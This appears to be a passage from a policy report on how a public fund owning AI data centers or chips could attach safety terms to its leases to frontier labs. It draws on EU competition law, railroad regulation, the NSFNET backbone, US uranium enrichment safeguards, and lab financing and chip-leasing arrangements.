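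Safety terms alone give a tenant no advantage because they add to its costs, but a fund that pays a lab to accept them may be giving it one. The 5 percent discount suggested earlier would cost about $0.7 billion a year, and a private landlord would be very unlikely to give up that much rent to make AI safer. The European Commission might therefore treat the discount as aid even if it only covered the lab's costs of meeting the terms. Moving a lab to the front of the queue could also be aid if another lab would have paid more for the place.

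The fund could ask the Commission to approve the discount before granting it. If the fund granted it first and the Commission later found the aid unlawful, the lab would have to repay its value with interest. The EU's Court of Justice defined an exception in *Altmark* (2003) for payments that cover the cost of a public service, but a lab's testing of its own commercial product does not easily fit that exception.

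Article 102 prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. Its examples of abuse include making a contract depend on extra obligations that "have no connection with the subject of such contracts". A requirement to give notice of training on the fund's chips is obviously connected to renting them, but a rule about Tern's work on another company's chips may not be.

The prohibition would apply only if the fund were dominant. EU courts generally presume dominance at a market share of 50 percent. The 733,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier coverage example are less than 4 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But a regulator might count only large training clusters available immediately in Europe, and a fund could own half of those. The shortage that gives the fund bargaining power could therefore also make it dominant.

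A dominant fund could try to justify a term by its safety benefits, but the nail-gun maker Hilti failed with a similar argument. Hilti said it had restricted the use of rival nails in its guns because those nails were dangerous. In 1991 an EU court ruled that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative against products it considers unsafe when public authorities have that job. Hilti also stood to gain sales from its restriction, whereas a fund that owns no AI lab would not. Still, a fund could more easily defend a test that no regulator performs than a stricter version of a test the EU's AI Act already requires.

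The AI Act may also restrict a fund directly. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting AI development unless the Act authorises it. An opponent could argue that a state-owned fund restricts development through its leases, much as Wisconsin tried to regulate through its purchasing. The fund would reply that labs could rent elsewhere.

Besides limiting switching charges, the EU's Data Act makes an unfair term about data unenforceable if one business imposed it on another that tried and failed to negotiate it. The Act presumes a term unfair if it lets the stronger business significantly harm the other by using its trade secrets. A term requiring detailed electrical recordings could therefore be a problem, but one requiring only an auditor's yes-or-no report should not be. Cloud customers also have a right to retrieve their data when they leave, so where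 that right applies, the fund could not keep Tern's model weights as security against a breach.

### Equal access and the railroad precedent

Some writers think publicly supported computing should be open to everyone on equal terms. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) bases this argument on the history of American railroads. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 gave railroad companies land and 30-year loans. The government secured low rates for its own freight but did not protect farmers in towns with only one line. They could pay twice as much per unit of weight for a short trip as other customers paid for a longer trip on a competitive route. In 1887 Congress created a railroad regulator and banned "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage".

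Brookings wants the same equal-access rule for publicly backed AI infrastructure, even when private companies own it. It treats computing capacity, along with data and algorithms, as something people can share without using it up. That is true of a data file, but a chip-hour can be used only once. A fund with a full cluster must turn customers away, so in practice equal access means choosing among them by published rules.

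Uniform safety conditions are compatible with that principle. The 1887 law banned only undue preferences, and a railroad could still require every shipper of explosives to pack them safely. A notice threshold of 10^26 operations treats labs differently because their training runs differ in size. The fund should also scale fixed costs to the tenant's size. A $2 million audit would be about 0.3 percent of Tern's yearly rent but a third of the yearly rent for a startup leasing 500 chips at the same price per chip. Exempting the startup would be fair, since 500 chips would take about 16 years to reach the threshold.

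Private bargaining is harder to reconcile with equal access. Railroads gave secret rebates to their biggest customers until Congress banned the practice in 1903, and a lab that supplied most of a fund's income could secretly negotiate a weaker testing clause. Publishing the standard terms and every exception would let smaller tenants demand equal treatment. Terms that govern a tenant's whole company also fit poorly with the railroad tradition, in which a carrier could reject a leaking barrel but had no right to inspect the shipper's warehouse.

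### Whether the fund's mandate permits costly terms

A fund's managers also need authority under its founding law to set conditions. Alaska's statute requires the managers of its Permanent Fund to invest prudently while maximising expected total return. New Zealand's superannuation fund must maximise return without undue risk, but it must also avoid harming the country's reputation as a responsible member of the world community. The duty to protect that reputation gives its managers more room than Alaska's have to set safety terms that reduce income.

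Under a mandate like Alaska's, managers can still defend terms that protect the fund's property or cost it little. How much a term costs depends on the market. In the weak-market example, losing the large lab cost the fund $7.2 billion, so a testing clause that made the lab 10 percentage points more likely to leave would cost it an expected $720 million. In a shortage, when another lab would take the cluster at the same rent, the expected cost would be close to zero.

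A fund with investments throughout the economy can make a broader financial argument. If an AI accident would reduce the value of a $2 trillion portfolio by 1 percent, preventing it would save $20 billion. Spending $0.7 billion a year on rent discounts would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of the accident by at least 3.5 percentage points. Managers would struggle to show that one fund's leases had such a large effect. A fund that owns only data centers could not make this argument.

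Norway's oil fund seeks the highest possible return at acceptable risk. Its mandate keeps it from investing in Norway, so the government would have to change the rules before the fund could build clusters there. Since 2004 the fund has been able to exclude companies on ethical grounds, even if this reduces returns. But in November 2025 parliament suspended those exclusions for a review, after the finance minister warned that they could force the fund to sell its shares in large technology companies. Managers who relied on a general ethical exception to impose expensive safety terms could lose that exception for similar reasons.

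An explicit safety mandate would protect managers better, but it could weaken a state fund's case in court. Wisconsin lost partly because it admitted that its blacklist was meant to deter violations of labour law. A founding statute that required a fund to police AI labs would give Tern's lawyers similar evidence. A state legislature could reduce this risk by authorising terms that protect the fund's property, income and reputation, and leaving any wider duties for AI labs to ordinary legislation. Congress could give a federal fund an explicit safety purpose without this risk.

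## Earlier cases: the NSFNET backbone and American uranium enrichment

Two American agencies set conditions for outsiders who depended on what they supplied. The National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a national computer network called NSFNET from 1985 to 1995 and tried to keep commercial traffic off its main lines. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and its successors enriched uranium for foreign reactors and required buyers to accept safeguards, meaning promises and inspections to keep the material out of weapons. In both cases, competitors later gave users an alternative. NSF's rule then disappeared, but many of the nuclear conditions survived because the competitors adopted them.

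### NSFNET's research-only rule

NSFNET connected universities to one another and to NSF's supercomputer centers. Regional networks joined the campus networks, and a backbone of long-distance lines joined the regions. In November 1987 NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The new backbone was running by July 1988, according to Living Internet's *NSFNET*. NSF did not own the lines or the routers, but it helped pay for the service and decided what people could use it for, much as a public fund with a cloud platform would.

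A short acceptable-use policy set the rules. An interim version, NSFNET (1990), required all use to be consistent with the network's purpose of supporting research and education. A later version, NSFNET (1992), let the research arms of companies use the network if they were doing open scholarly work, and added, "Use for other purposes is not acceptable." A company could announce a new product for researchers but could not advertise it.

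NSF thought it had little freedom to be more generous, because its founding law was about science and education. Stephen Wolff, who ran its networking division, told an online discussion group that the 1992 revision would be the "most liberal possible interpretation" of that law (Wolff 1992, *Scriptural Texts for Acceptable Use*).

This workload-only term covered traffic that crossed the backbone. NSF expected the regional networks to write their own policies for everything else. Two companies in the same region could do business over their regional network if its rules allowed, but they could not send the same messages across the country on the backbone.

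Merit could check which network a packet of data came from, but not why somebody had sent it. A professor's research data and consulting invoices, for example, could come from the same campus network. So NSF relied mostly on the regional networks to explain the policy and on users to follow it, and NSF staff settled doubtful cases.

Companies that wanted to do business online across the country needed a network other than the NSFNET backbone. By 1990 two private firms, UUNET and Performance Systems International (PSI), were selling long-distance internet service with no research-only rule. In 1991 they and a Californian network, CERFnet, set up the Commercial Internet Exchange, whose members carried one another's traffic free of charge, whatever its purpose. Its chairman, Mitchell Kapor, testified at the hearing published as the House Subcommittee on Science's *Management of NSF Network*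 (1992).

Meanwhile, commercial traffic had begun to use the backbone's own lines. In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI formed a nonprofit company, Advanced Network and Services, to run the backbone. Wolff also let it sell service to commercial users, provided those users paid at least the full average cost of their connections and added traffic. PSI's president, William Schrader, complained that other companies could not compete fairly with a firm that also held the government contract.

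The same lines then carried research traffic subject to NSF's policy and commercial traffic exempt from it. The exemption made sense because the policy was meant to protect a research subsidy, and users who covered their own costs didn't draw on that subsidy. But a safety condition on public computing would be useless if a developer renting it could avoid the condition by paying full price.

In October 1992, Congress allowed the National Science Foundation (NSF) to support networks with substantial non-research use if that use also made them better for research. NSF's *Network Access Point Manager Routing Arbiter Regional Network Providers* (1993) invited bids to run the access points where private networks would meet, and to build a separate high-speed network for research. NSF closed the old backbone on April 30, 1995, when the internet had more than 50,000 networks. The old backbone's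 research restrictions continued on the new high-speed network, but the commercial providers had no reason to adopt them.

Wolff and other internet pioneers wrote in 1997 that NSF had intended its policy to encourage private long-distance networks. A similar shift to private providers would be a failure for a public fund that attaches safety terms to its services, because the labs it most wanted to influence would be working under those providers' rules instead.

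### The safeguards on American uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope U-235, and most power reactors need about 3 percent. Enrichment raises the proportion. A utility would send natural uranium to one of the AEC's three plants and pay by the separative work unit (SWU), a measure of the enrichment required. A 1,000-megawatt power station needs 80,000 to 120,000 units a year.

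Before a foreign utility could buy, its government usually had to sign an "agreement for cooperation" with the United States. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, examined these agreements after two decades of use. GAO's *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980) lists their usual terms:

- The buyer would not use the material for weapons, weapons research or any other nuclear explosive.
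- It would not pass the material to another country without American permission.
- It would keep records of the material, report on it and admit inspectors.
- It would reprocess used fuel, which separates out plutonium, only with American approval or in plants that both sides accepted.
- After a breach, the United States could suspend or end the agreement and demand the material back.

These duties followed the material, much as most of the duties in Tern AI's lease follow the models it brings to the cluster. They did not cover a country's other reactors or uranium. American officials did the inspections at first, and in 1963 the United States began handing that work to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

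In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor and a reprocessing plant that the agency did not inspect. The United States had sold heavy water for the reactor on condition that India use it for peaceful purposes, and India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Later American agreements dealt with the ambiguity by banning nuclear explosives of any kind.

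The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 went much further by requiring countries without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities, including those that used nothing American. In the language of the lease, Congress had replaced a term about the material with a company-wide one. The Act also extended American rights to approve reprocessing and required officials to renegotiate older agreements.

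Large customers resisted the new controls. The European Community would not accept those on reprocessing, and American presidents renewed its exemption every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996. In May 1981 GAO reported that the Act had achieved little, partly because other countries had not widely accepted it. India would not open its whole nuclear programme to inspection. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's power reactors at Tarapur, France agreed in 1982 to supply it instead. France kept the existing safeguards on those reactors but did not insist on inspecting the rest of India's programme.

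### The closed order books

Four years before the Act, the United States had run out of enrichment to sell. In 1973 the AEC began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery and to commit for at least ten years. Customers needing first deliveries between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by June 30, 1974. As the deadline approached, utilities rushed to reserve fuel.

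GAO reported in early 1975 that signed and pending contracts would have required fuel for reactors with a combined capacity of 364,000 megawatts, but the three plants could fuel about 320,000 megawatts at most. The AEC stopped signing contracts on June 9, 1974, with 15 American and 78 foreign requests waiting or expected soon.

If the AEC had served foreign customers in order, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 firm contracts it wanted and Western Europe only 1 of 33. After talks with the State Department, the AEC moved five contracts from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain, and a sixth to Puerto Rico. It granted firm contracts for all 15 American requests and 33 of the foreign ones. It offered the other 45 foreign customers contracts that depended on American regulators approving recycled plutonium as reactor fuel, though President Nixon promised to supply them even without that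 approval. During the freeze, the AEC also signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran to honour commitments Nixon had made.

The AEC then stopped taking orders for four years. When the government resumed sales in the summer of 1978, it offered a more flexible contract under which it shared the risk with the utility, an official told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Market shares and rival suppliers

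In *Uranium Enrichment*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Mahrenholz and Quasebarth (1983) estimated the American share of enrichment. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) has figures for reactor exports, a related market with the same safeguards.

| Market outside the Soviet bloc | Period | American share |
|---|---|---|
| All enrichment | 1969–1979 | 70–100% |
| Enrichment for foreign customers | 1983 | Less than 60% |
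| Enrichment for foreign customers | About 1993 (forecast) | Less than 35% |
| Exports of power reactors | 1970–1973 | 86% |
| Exports of power reactors | 1974–1979 | Less than 50% |

Three rivals took the enrichment business. Urenco belonged to Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Eurodif, led by France, opened a large plant in 1979. The Soviet Union had been selling enrichment to Western Europe since the early 1970s, at prices meant to be slightly below the AEC's and on terms customers considered more flexible.

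The American government kept its last diffusion plant, in Kentucky, in use until 2013, although by then a private company was running it.

### Why customers left

Europeans wanted independence from American enrichment before the order books closed and before the 1978 Act. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty that led to Urenco in 1970. *International contracts on uranium enrichment* (1973), a French conference paper, argued that having only one supplier made these contracts strongly political and that users should develop an alternative. Europe would probably have built some of its own plants even if the American terms had never changed.

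Unreliable supply then made the alternatives more urgent. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth name the closed order books and the 1973 oil embargo as reasons European countries stepped up their efforts. The rush of June 1974 suggests that many utilities would still have bought American fuel if they could. In March, the AEC's Brussels office had reported little European interest in long contracts, but by the deadline Western Europe had made 33 requests. GAO thought doubts about whether Urenco and Eurodif would be ready on time might explain part of the change.

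Late delivery of reactor fuel could cost far more than a high fuel price. Witnesses told Congress that fuel costs little compared with a reactor, but that the whole investment "can be rendered useless if fuel is not there on time" (Montange, 1986, *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*).

By 1983 price had become a clear disadvantage for the United States, which charged $140 a unit while its competitors charged $100 to $120. A power station that needed 100,000 units a year paid an extra $2 million to $4 million to buy American. Running the old plants cost only about $100 a unit. The rest of the price covered research, a new centrifuge plant and overheads, because the law required the government to recover its full costs. Foreign suppliers could adjust their prices more freely.

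The effect of the stricter terms is the hardest to isolate. GAO's September 1980 study found little evidence that the 1978 Act itself had reduced export sales, and it could not determine the Act's overall effect on competitiveness. Much of the decline also came before the Act. In October 1977 GAO reported industry figures showing that the American share of reactor orders had fallen from 85 percent in the years through 1972 to 42 percent over the next three years.

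But American policy had been tightening before Congress passed the Act. GAO concluded that restrictions on exporting enrichment technology and controls on reprocessing contributed to the loss of reactor orders in Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977. In November 1980 it added that some European customers had decided against American fuel partly because they could not tell when Washington would claim the right to approve reprocessing. Washington sometimes allowed reprocessing only as a last resort. Uncertainty about how the United States would use its discretion deterred those customers, as did the rule itself.

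GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* (1985) lists five causes of the programme's decline, including foreign competition, high prices and slower growth in nuclear power, but not safeguards. The stricter terms therefore probably lost the programme some sales, but fewer than the other causes did. A lab might likewise tolerate a demanding test more readily than an approval process with unpredictable timing and outcome.

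The government tried to keep its influence by building more capacity, just as demand fell short of the forecasts. By 1980 its plants ran at about 40 percent of capacity. It spent about $2.8 billion on centrifuge technology through 1985 and then abandoned the new plant. According to Montange, plants outside the Soviet bloc could produce 41.5 million units a year in 1985, but demand was only 22 million, and the United States had about three-quarters of the surplus capacity. Customers could now choose among suppliers, and GAO had already called reliance on enrichment to influence other countries "an outdated and unrealistic idea".

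### The suppliers' guidelines

The United States had begun working on common terms while it still dominated the market. It opened talks with other nuclear exporters in 1974, and in February 1978 they published shared guidelines. Buyers had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, accept international safeguards on what they imported, and protect it from theft. GAO described these as minimum rules, less strict than American law.

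The guidelines limited what a customer could gain by changing supplier. When India turned to France for fuel, it avoided inspection of its whole programme but still had to accept safeguards at Tarapur. Other exporters gradually moved toward the stricter American position. In 1992 the suppliers' group made it a general condition of supply that buyers accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities, though it granted India an exemption in 2008.

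Some differences between suppliers remained for years. In 1989, GAO reported that the Soviet Union required Eastern bloc countries and Finland, but not its other international customers, to return their used fuel.

### Comparing the two cases

The table compares the cases on four points that would also matter for a lease.

| | NSFNET backbone | American enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Private backbones within about two years of the 1988 upgrade | Soviet supply from the early 1970s; large European supply from 1979 |
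| Ease of checking | Merit could see where traffic came from but not its purpose | Inspectors could measure material and compare it with records |
| Cost of the terms | Almost nothing for researchers; prohibitive for ordinary business | Low for most power stations; high for countries that wanted to reprocess fuel or keep other sites closed |
| Other suppliers' terms | Commercial networks sold service without the rule | Shared minimum from 1978; inspection of whole programmes from 1992 |

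Alternatives weakened the public supplier's position in both cases, as the earlier model of a lab's choice would predict. The best explanation for why the nuclear terms lasted is that a country that left the United States for France still faced many of the same conditions. Companies could escape the NSFNET backbone's research-only rule by moving to PSI.

Two cases can't establish this as a general rule, and the suppliers' motives differed. France and the Soviet Union also wanted to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons, whereas PSI had nothing to gain from keeping business customers off its network. Cloud companies would be more likely to copy a fund's safety terms if they too feared the harm those terms were meant to prevent, or if a regulator required them to.

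The nuclear suppliers began with terms that put little burden on most buyers and took 14 more years to agree on the demanding one. A public fund could also start with the lighter terms. Other cloud providers might fairly soon copy a duty to report stolen model weights, because it puts little burden on an honest customer. A 30-day test before release is more like American control over reprocessing, because it gives an outsider influence over the customer's plans.

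Easy checks helped enforce the nuclear terms, but only where inspectors had access. They could count fuel rods at a declared reactor, but in 1974 they had no right to visit the Indian plants that produced the plutonium. Similarly, a fund that meters its own cluster would not be able to check a lab's work on other clouds.

### Where the comparison with computing fails

New computing capacity can come online much faster than new enrichment capacity. GAO put the lead time for an enrichment plant at about eight years. The Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group described a planned private plant, never built, that would cost nearly $3 billion and open in the early to mid-1980s. xAI needed only about four months to fill an existing building in Memphis with chips. The United States had years to negotiate the suppliers' guidelines before its rivals could meet most of the demand, but a public fund might have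 only months before a dissatisfied tenant could move.

Work also moves more easily between data centers than between enrichment suppliers. A utility that changed supplier had to arrange new deliveries and might already have committed to the old one for ten years. A lab can move its finished models almost at once, but not its large training runs. NSFNET was more like computing, since a network could reroute its traffic once it had another connection.

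A typical reactor also replaces a third of its fuel about every 18 months, so a supplier could eventually shut it down by withholding deliveries. A trained model, by contrast, does not wear out, and its owner can run it on anyone's chips. The fund has influence more like a fuel supplier's when a lab needs large clusters to train its next model.

Nuclear safeguards also involved monitoring a physical quantity. A bomb takes about 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to a 1977 White House estimate that GAO cites. No comparable number of computing operations separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one.

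The starting positions differ even more. The United States began with almost the whole market outside the Soviet bloc and could offer customers military alliances and aid as well as fuel. A public fund would start with a small share of frontier compute and could offer only a lease. The enrichment case therefore shows how a dominant supplier can spread its terms before losing its lead, but a new fund would not be dominant.

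## Developers that run their own data centers

Self-hosted development is AI development on hardware that the developer or its parent company controls. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI work mostly this way. They used just over half of the five labs' compute in the earlier estimates, and a public fund has no lease with them that could include safety terms. OpenAI and Anthropic still rent, but both are taking more control of the buildings and chips they use. A fund that owns those buildings or chips may still be able to set terms for them.

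### Degrees of self-hosting

| Arrangement | Examples | Who controls the machines | Contract a public owner could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company owns the chips and most of the buildings | Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | The parent company | None for its own chips; a lease for any extra capacity |
| Lab leases a building and obtains chips separately | Anthropic's direct leases | The lab, often through a contractor | Building lease, chip lease or loan guarantee |
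| Lab rents a finished cloud service | Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have used so far | The cloud provider | Cloud contract |

The fund can monitor or limit much less of what a lab does if the lab leases a public building and brings its own chips than if it uses a public cloud.

A company that owns its chips and buildings may still buy electricity from a public supplier. In November 2024 the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority agreed to supply 150 megawatts to xAI's data center in Memphis. The Authority could have asked for safety terms, but xAI was already generating its own power there with gas turbines. American utilities also generally have to treat similar customers alike, which makes a clause about AI models hard to justify.

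Large technology companies don't always fully own the buildings they use. Epoch AI notes that outside investors will own part of Hyperion, the campus Meta is building in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took an 80 percent stake in 2025, and Meta leases the buildings back, initially for four years. A public fund could also buy a stake and become Meta's landlord, but Meta had no trouble finding private money, so it would have little reason to accept safety terms in exchange for public money.

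### Anthropic's direct leases

Anthropic buys little equipment itself. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, equal to about 5 percent of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the period. By June 30 it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion at the end of 2025. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) takes these figures from the company's October IPO filing.

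The lease total overstates the move toward self-hosting. Under American accounting rules, a contract that reserves particular machines for one customer can count as a lease even if a cloud company runs them. Forlini reports a narrower figure of $125.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, for five-year leases under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Anthropic began signing these leases around the end of September.

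Under Anthropic Direct, partners find the sites, secure the power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside. The filing describes the strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). The first facility began operating in 2026, and the filing names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. Anthropic expects the program to make up a growing share of its compute spending.

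Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the ownership of five sites that Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic, which together have 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. At each site, a separate project company borrows money, builds and owns the data center, and leases it to Fluidstack, which leases it to Anthropic. A public fund that owned one of the project companies would therefore need Fluidstack to pass the fund's safety terms on to Anthropic.

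Anthropic has also looked for leases without an intermediary. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports early talks to lease up to 1 gigawatt directly from a developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky from the developer TeraWulf. Direct leases would suit a public landlord because it could set terms for the lab itself.

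In August 2026 Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Singapore's GIC, a public investor, will own Theseus together with funds that Macquarie manages. Theseus's main tenant will be a frontier lab, whereas GIC's venture with Equinix mainly serves cloud companies. The announcement includes a promise that Anthropic will cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices from the sites, but no mention of AI safety terms. GIC would probably need Macquarie's agreement to add some.

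### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI is renting a very large campus and designing one of its own. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease in Pike County, Ohio, for about 8 gigawatts, more than four times the capacity it had at the end of 2025. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will own and operate the campus. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described the deal as completing OpenAI's shift from building data centers to renting them.

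But less than four weeks before signing in Ohio, OpenAI had announced a data center in Georgia that it is designing and developing itself, with a contract for 3.2 gigawatts of power, according to its *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. 金融界's *OpenAI拟投资逾300亿美元建设佐治亚州AI数据中心园区 加码全球算力布局* (2026) reports that Sachin Katti, who leads OpenAI's compute strategy, expected the full site to cost more than $30 billion. Katti was looking for partners to help finance and build it, and did not rule out OpenAI running part of it. A public fund could be one of those partners, though OpenAI wants to control the design.

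Part of the Ohio campus will stand on land that the US Department of Energy controls, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026). The land was formerly part of a government uranium enrichment plant. A safety clause in the department's agreement would bind OpenAI only if SB Energy's lease also included it. The commitments in OpenAI's announcement (2026) concern energy costs, water, local jobs and community investment.

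### Leasing chips instead of selling them

Both labs are committing to buildings years before they choose all the chips that will go inside. Anthropic typically arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Its chip leases from the semiconductor company Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and building contracts run for 20, so a building could house four successive sets of leased chips. The owner of the chips can negotiate new terms every five years, but a public landlord might have to wait 20 years to add a clause it left out of the lease.

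An owner that sells its chips keeps much less control over them than one that leases them out. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company cannot use patent law to restrict a product it has sold. The seller can enforce a contract with its buyer, but that contract doesn't bind whoever buys the chip next. A fund that leases out chips keeps legal ownership of them, even when they are in someone else's building. Ownership would also help a state fund defend workload-only terms in court, because the fund would have a continuing interest in the equipment.

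Labs already accept conditions from companies that supply their chips or back their loans:

- Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity on Google's TPU chips from 2027. Anthropic's use of it depends on the lab's continued commercial performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*.
- Nvidia has promised up to $105 billion to support the Ohio project, and the data center will run "exclusively" on Nvidia chips, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US* reports.

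Nvidia is taking on much of the financial risk of the Ohio campus, though it will not own the site. SB Energy has a better chance of borrowing cheaply if Nvidia agrees to cover its losses should OpenAI leave and nobody else move in. A public fund could offer a similar guarantee in return for safety terms. The fund would need a separate penalty for breaches of those terms, because cancelling the guarantee would hurt the lenders who had relied on it.

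Under its agreement with Anthropic, Broadcom will accept notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash for up to $42 billion of chip rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13 percent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. On a $2 billion note, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $80 million a year. A public fund could adapt this penalty by charging a lab more until it corrected a breach of the fund's safety terms, while the chips kept running.

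However, lending a tenant its rent creates a conflict for the chip owner. Dina (2026) reports in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that Anthropic warned in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest. A fund that had lent Tern AI its rent would hesitate to stop the work that was supposed to repay the loan.

### Taking the chips back

Suppose an AI developer called Tern leases 50,000 chips from a public fund and installs them in a private landlord's building. Tern then hides a large training run, and the lease defines hiding one as a default. In nearly every American state, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial contracts, lets the owner of leased equipment take it back after a default without going to court, if it can do so without a breach of the peace. If Tern's guards refuse to open the door, the fund has to go to court.

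Before it delivers the chips, the fund should get the landlord's written agreement to let its staff in and make sure the contract is a real lease. If Tern can keep the chips at the end for a token payment, a court will probably treat the deal as a loan, with the chips as collateral. If Tern went bankrupt, the law would automatically block repossession until the court allowed it.

Moving the chips would mean moving 6,250 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or more than 800 tonnes in total. The fund would then need another building with enough power, which is hard to find because of the same shortage that makes its chips valuable. It would earn nothing from the chips until it found one.

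Switching the machines off in place is more practical. The same commercial code lets an owner make leased business equipment unusable without removing it. The fund could do this remotely if the chips needed regular permission to keep working, but an attacker who stole that control could shut down the cluster. Nvidia has publicly opposed building "kill switches" into its chips for this reason. A safer method is a three-way agreement that requires the contractor running the building to cut power to the servers when the enforcement panel orders it.

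An equipment lease can also give the fund the right to inspect the chips. An inspector could compare serial numbers with the lease to check whether all 50,000 chips are in the building, which would expose smuggling or an undeclared transfer to another site. The inspector could not tell from serial numbers what the chips are computing. To find out, the fund would need the power probes or signed reports described earlier, and the lease would have to give it the right to install the probes or receive the reports.

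The threat of repossession weakens as the chips age. Suppose leased chips provide a quarter of a lab's compute at first, and the lab's total compute then grows 3.3-fold each year, the rate Emberson estimates for the world as a whole. The same chips would provide about 8 percent after one year and 2 percent after two. The lab could still use them to serve customers, but losing them would no longer stop it from training its next model. The fund would therefore have to keep leasing the lab new chips on the same safety terms.

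### Financing vehicles

Private investors already own chips and lease them to a frontier lab. In one deal that Epoch AI describes, AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists for a single transaction), borrows money, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who have committed $34.5 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment.

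A public fund that set up such a vehicle could write safety terms into the lease. If it only lent to a vehicle that someone else controlled, it would have much less power to set those terms, unless it provided enough of the money to insist on them. Other lenders would also object to any clause that stopped the rent from a tenant that was paying on time. They would worry less about a fine taken from a deposit, or a rent increase like the one in Broadcom's notes, than about repossession.

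The deal releases its money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. This gives a chip owner an easy way to enforce its terms. Before each stage, a fund could require an auditor to confirm Tern's compliance, and if Tern had broken a term, the fund could hold back the next delivery while letting the chips already in use keep running. After the last delivery, the fund would lose this leverage and have to rely on deposits and rent.

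A fund would find it harder to persuade a lab to choose its financing vehicle over a private one. Epoch AI counts nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's buildings and chips, and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that limits frontier labs' growth. A fund that offered only money would compete with lenders that don't ask about AI safety.

Offering cheaper financing would give the fund bargaining power. Lenders charge 5.75 percent on a $24 billion portion of the debt that Broadcom guarantees, and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee. If the guarantee explained the whole gap, it would save $660 million a year on the $24 billion, but part of the gap exists because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

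A public guarantee worth that much would not cover the $1 billion a year that compliance cost the lab in the earlier example, but it could pay for lighter terms such as notice and audit. But Broadcom already provides this saving. If the fund guaranteed only the remaining $4.5 billion, it could save at most about $124 million a year. The fund's best opportunity is therefore with a lab that has no chip supplier willing to back its debts.

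### Stakes in chip plants

Nearly every developer needs new chips, including companies that own all their data centers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced AI chips that Nvidia, Google and other companies design. Taiwan's National Development Fund, a state investment fund, owns about 6.4 percent of TSMC and has a seat on its board. The fund is the kind of public owner this proposal describes, and TSMC has few real competitors.

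TSMC does not sell chips to most AI labs. It makes them for designers such as Nvidia, which usually supplies server makers, whose customers include the cloud companies that rent to labs. A safety clause would have to be passed down through four separate contracts to bind OpenAI. Only two might be needed to bind Google DeepMind, which no public data center owner can reach as a landlord, because Broadcom has TSMC make TPUs and supplies them to Google.

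Every company in the supply chain would have to agree to pass the clause on, and Nvidia would lose sales if its customers refused it. TSMC could in theory insist, because its customers have few alternatives. In that respect, TSMC is more like the United States when it dominated uranium enrichment than like a new public fund. The enrichment case also suggests that customers would invest more in rival plants if they saw TSMC's terms as a threat.

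The National Development Fund could not by itself make TSMC do this. It has one vote on the board, and the other directors would probably see a safety clause as a risk to sales. The American government owns a larger percentage of Intel than the Fund does of TSMC, but it has even less say over the company. When it acquired its shares in August 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Intel has also been far behind TSMC in making AI chips for other companies, so a condition on its products would affect fewer labs.

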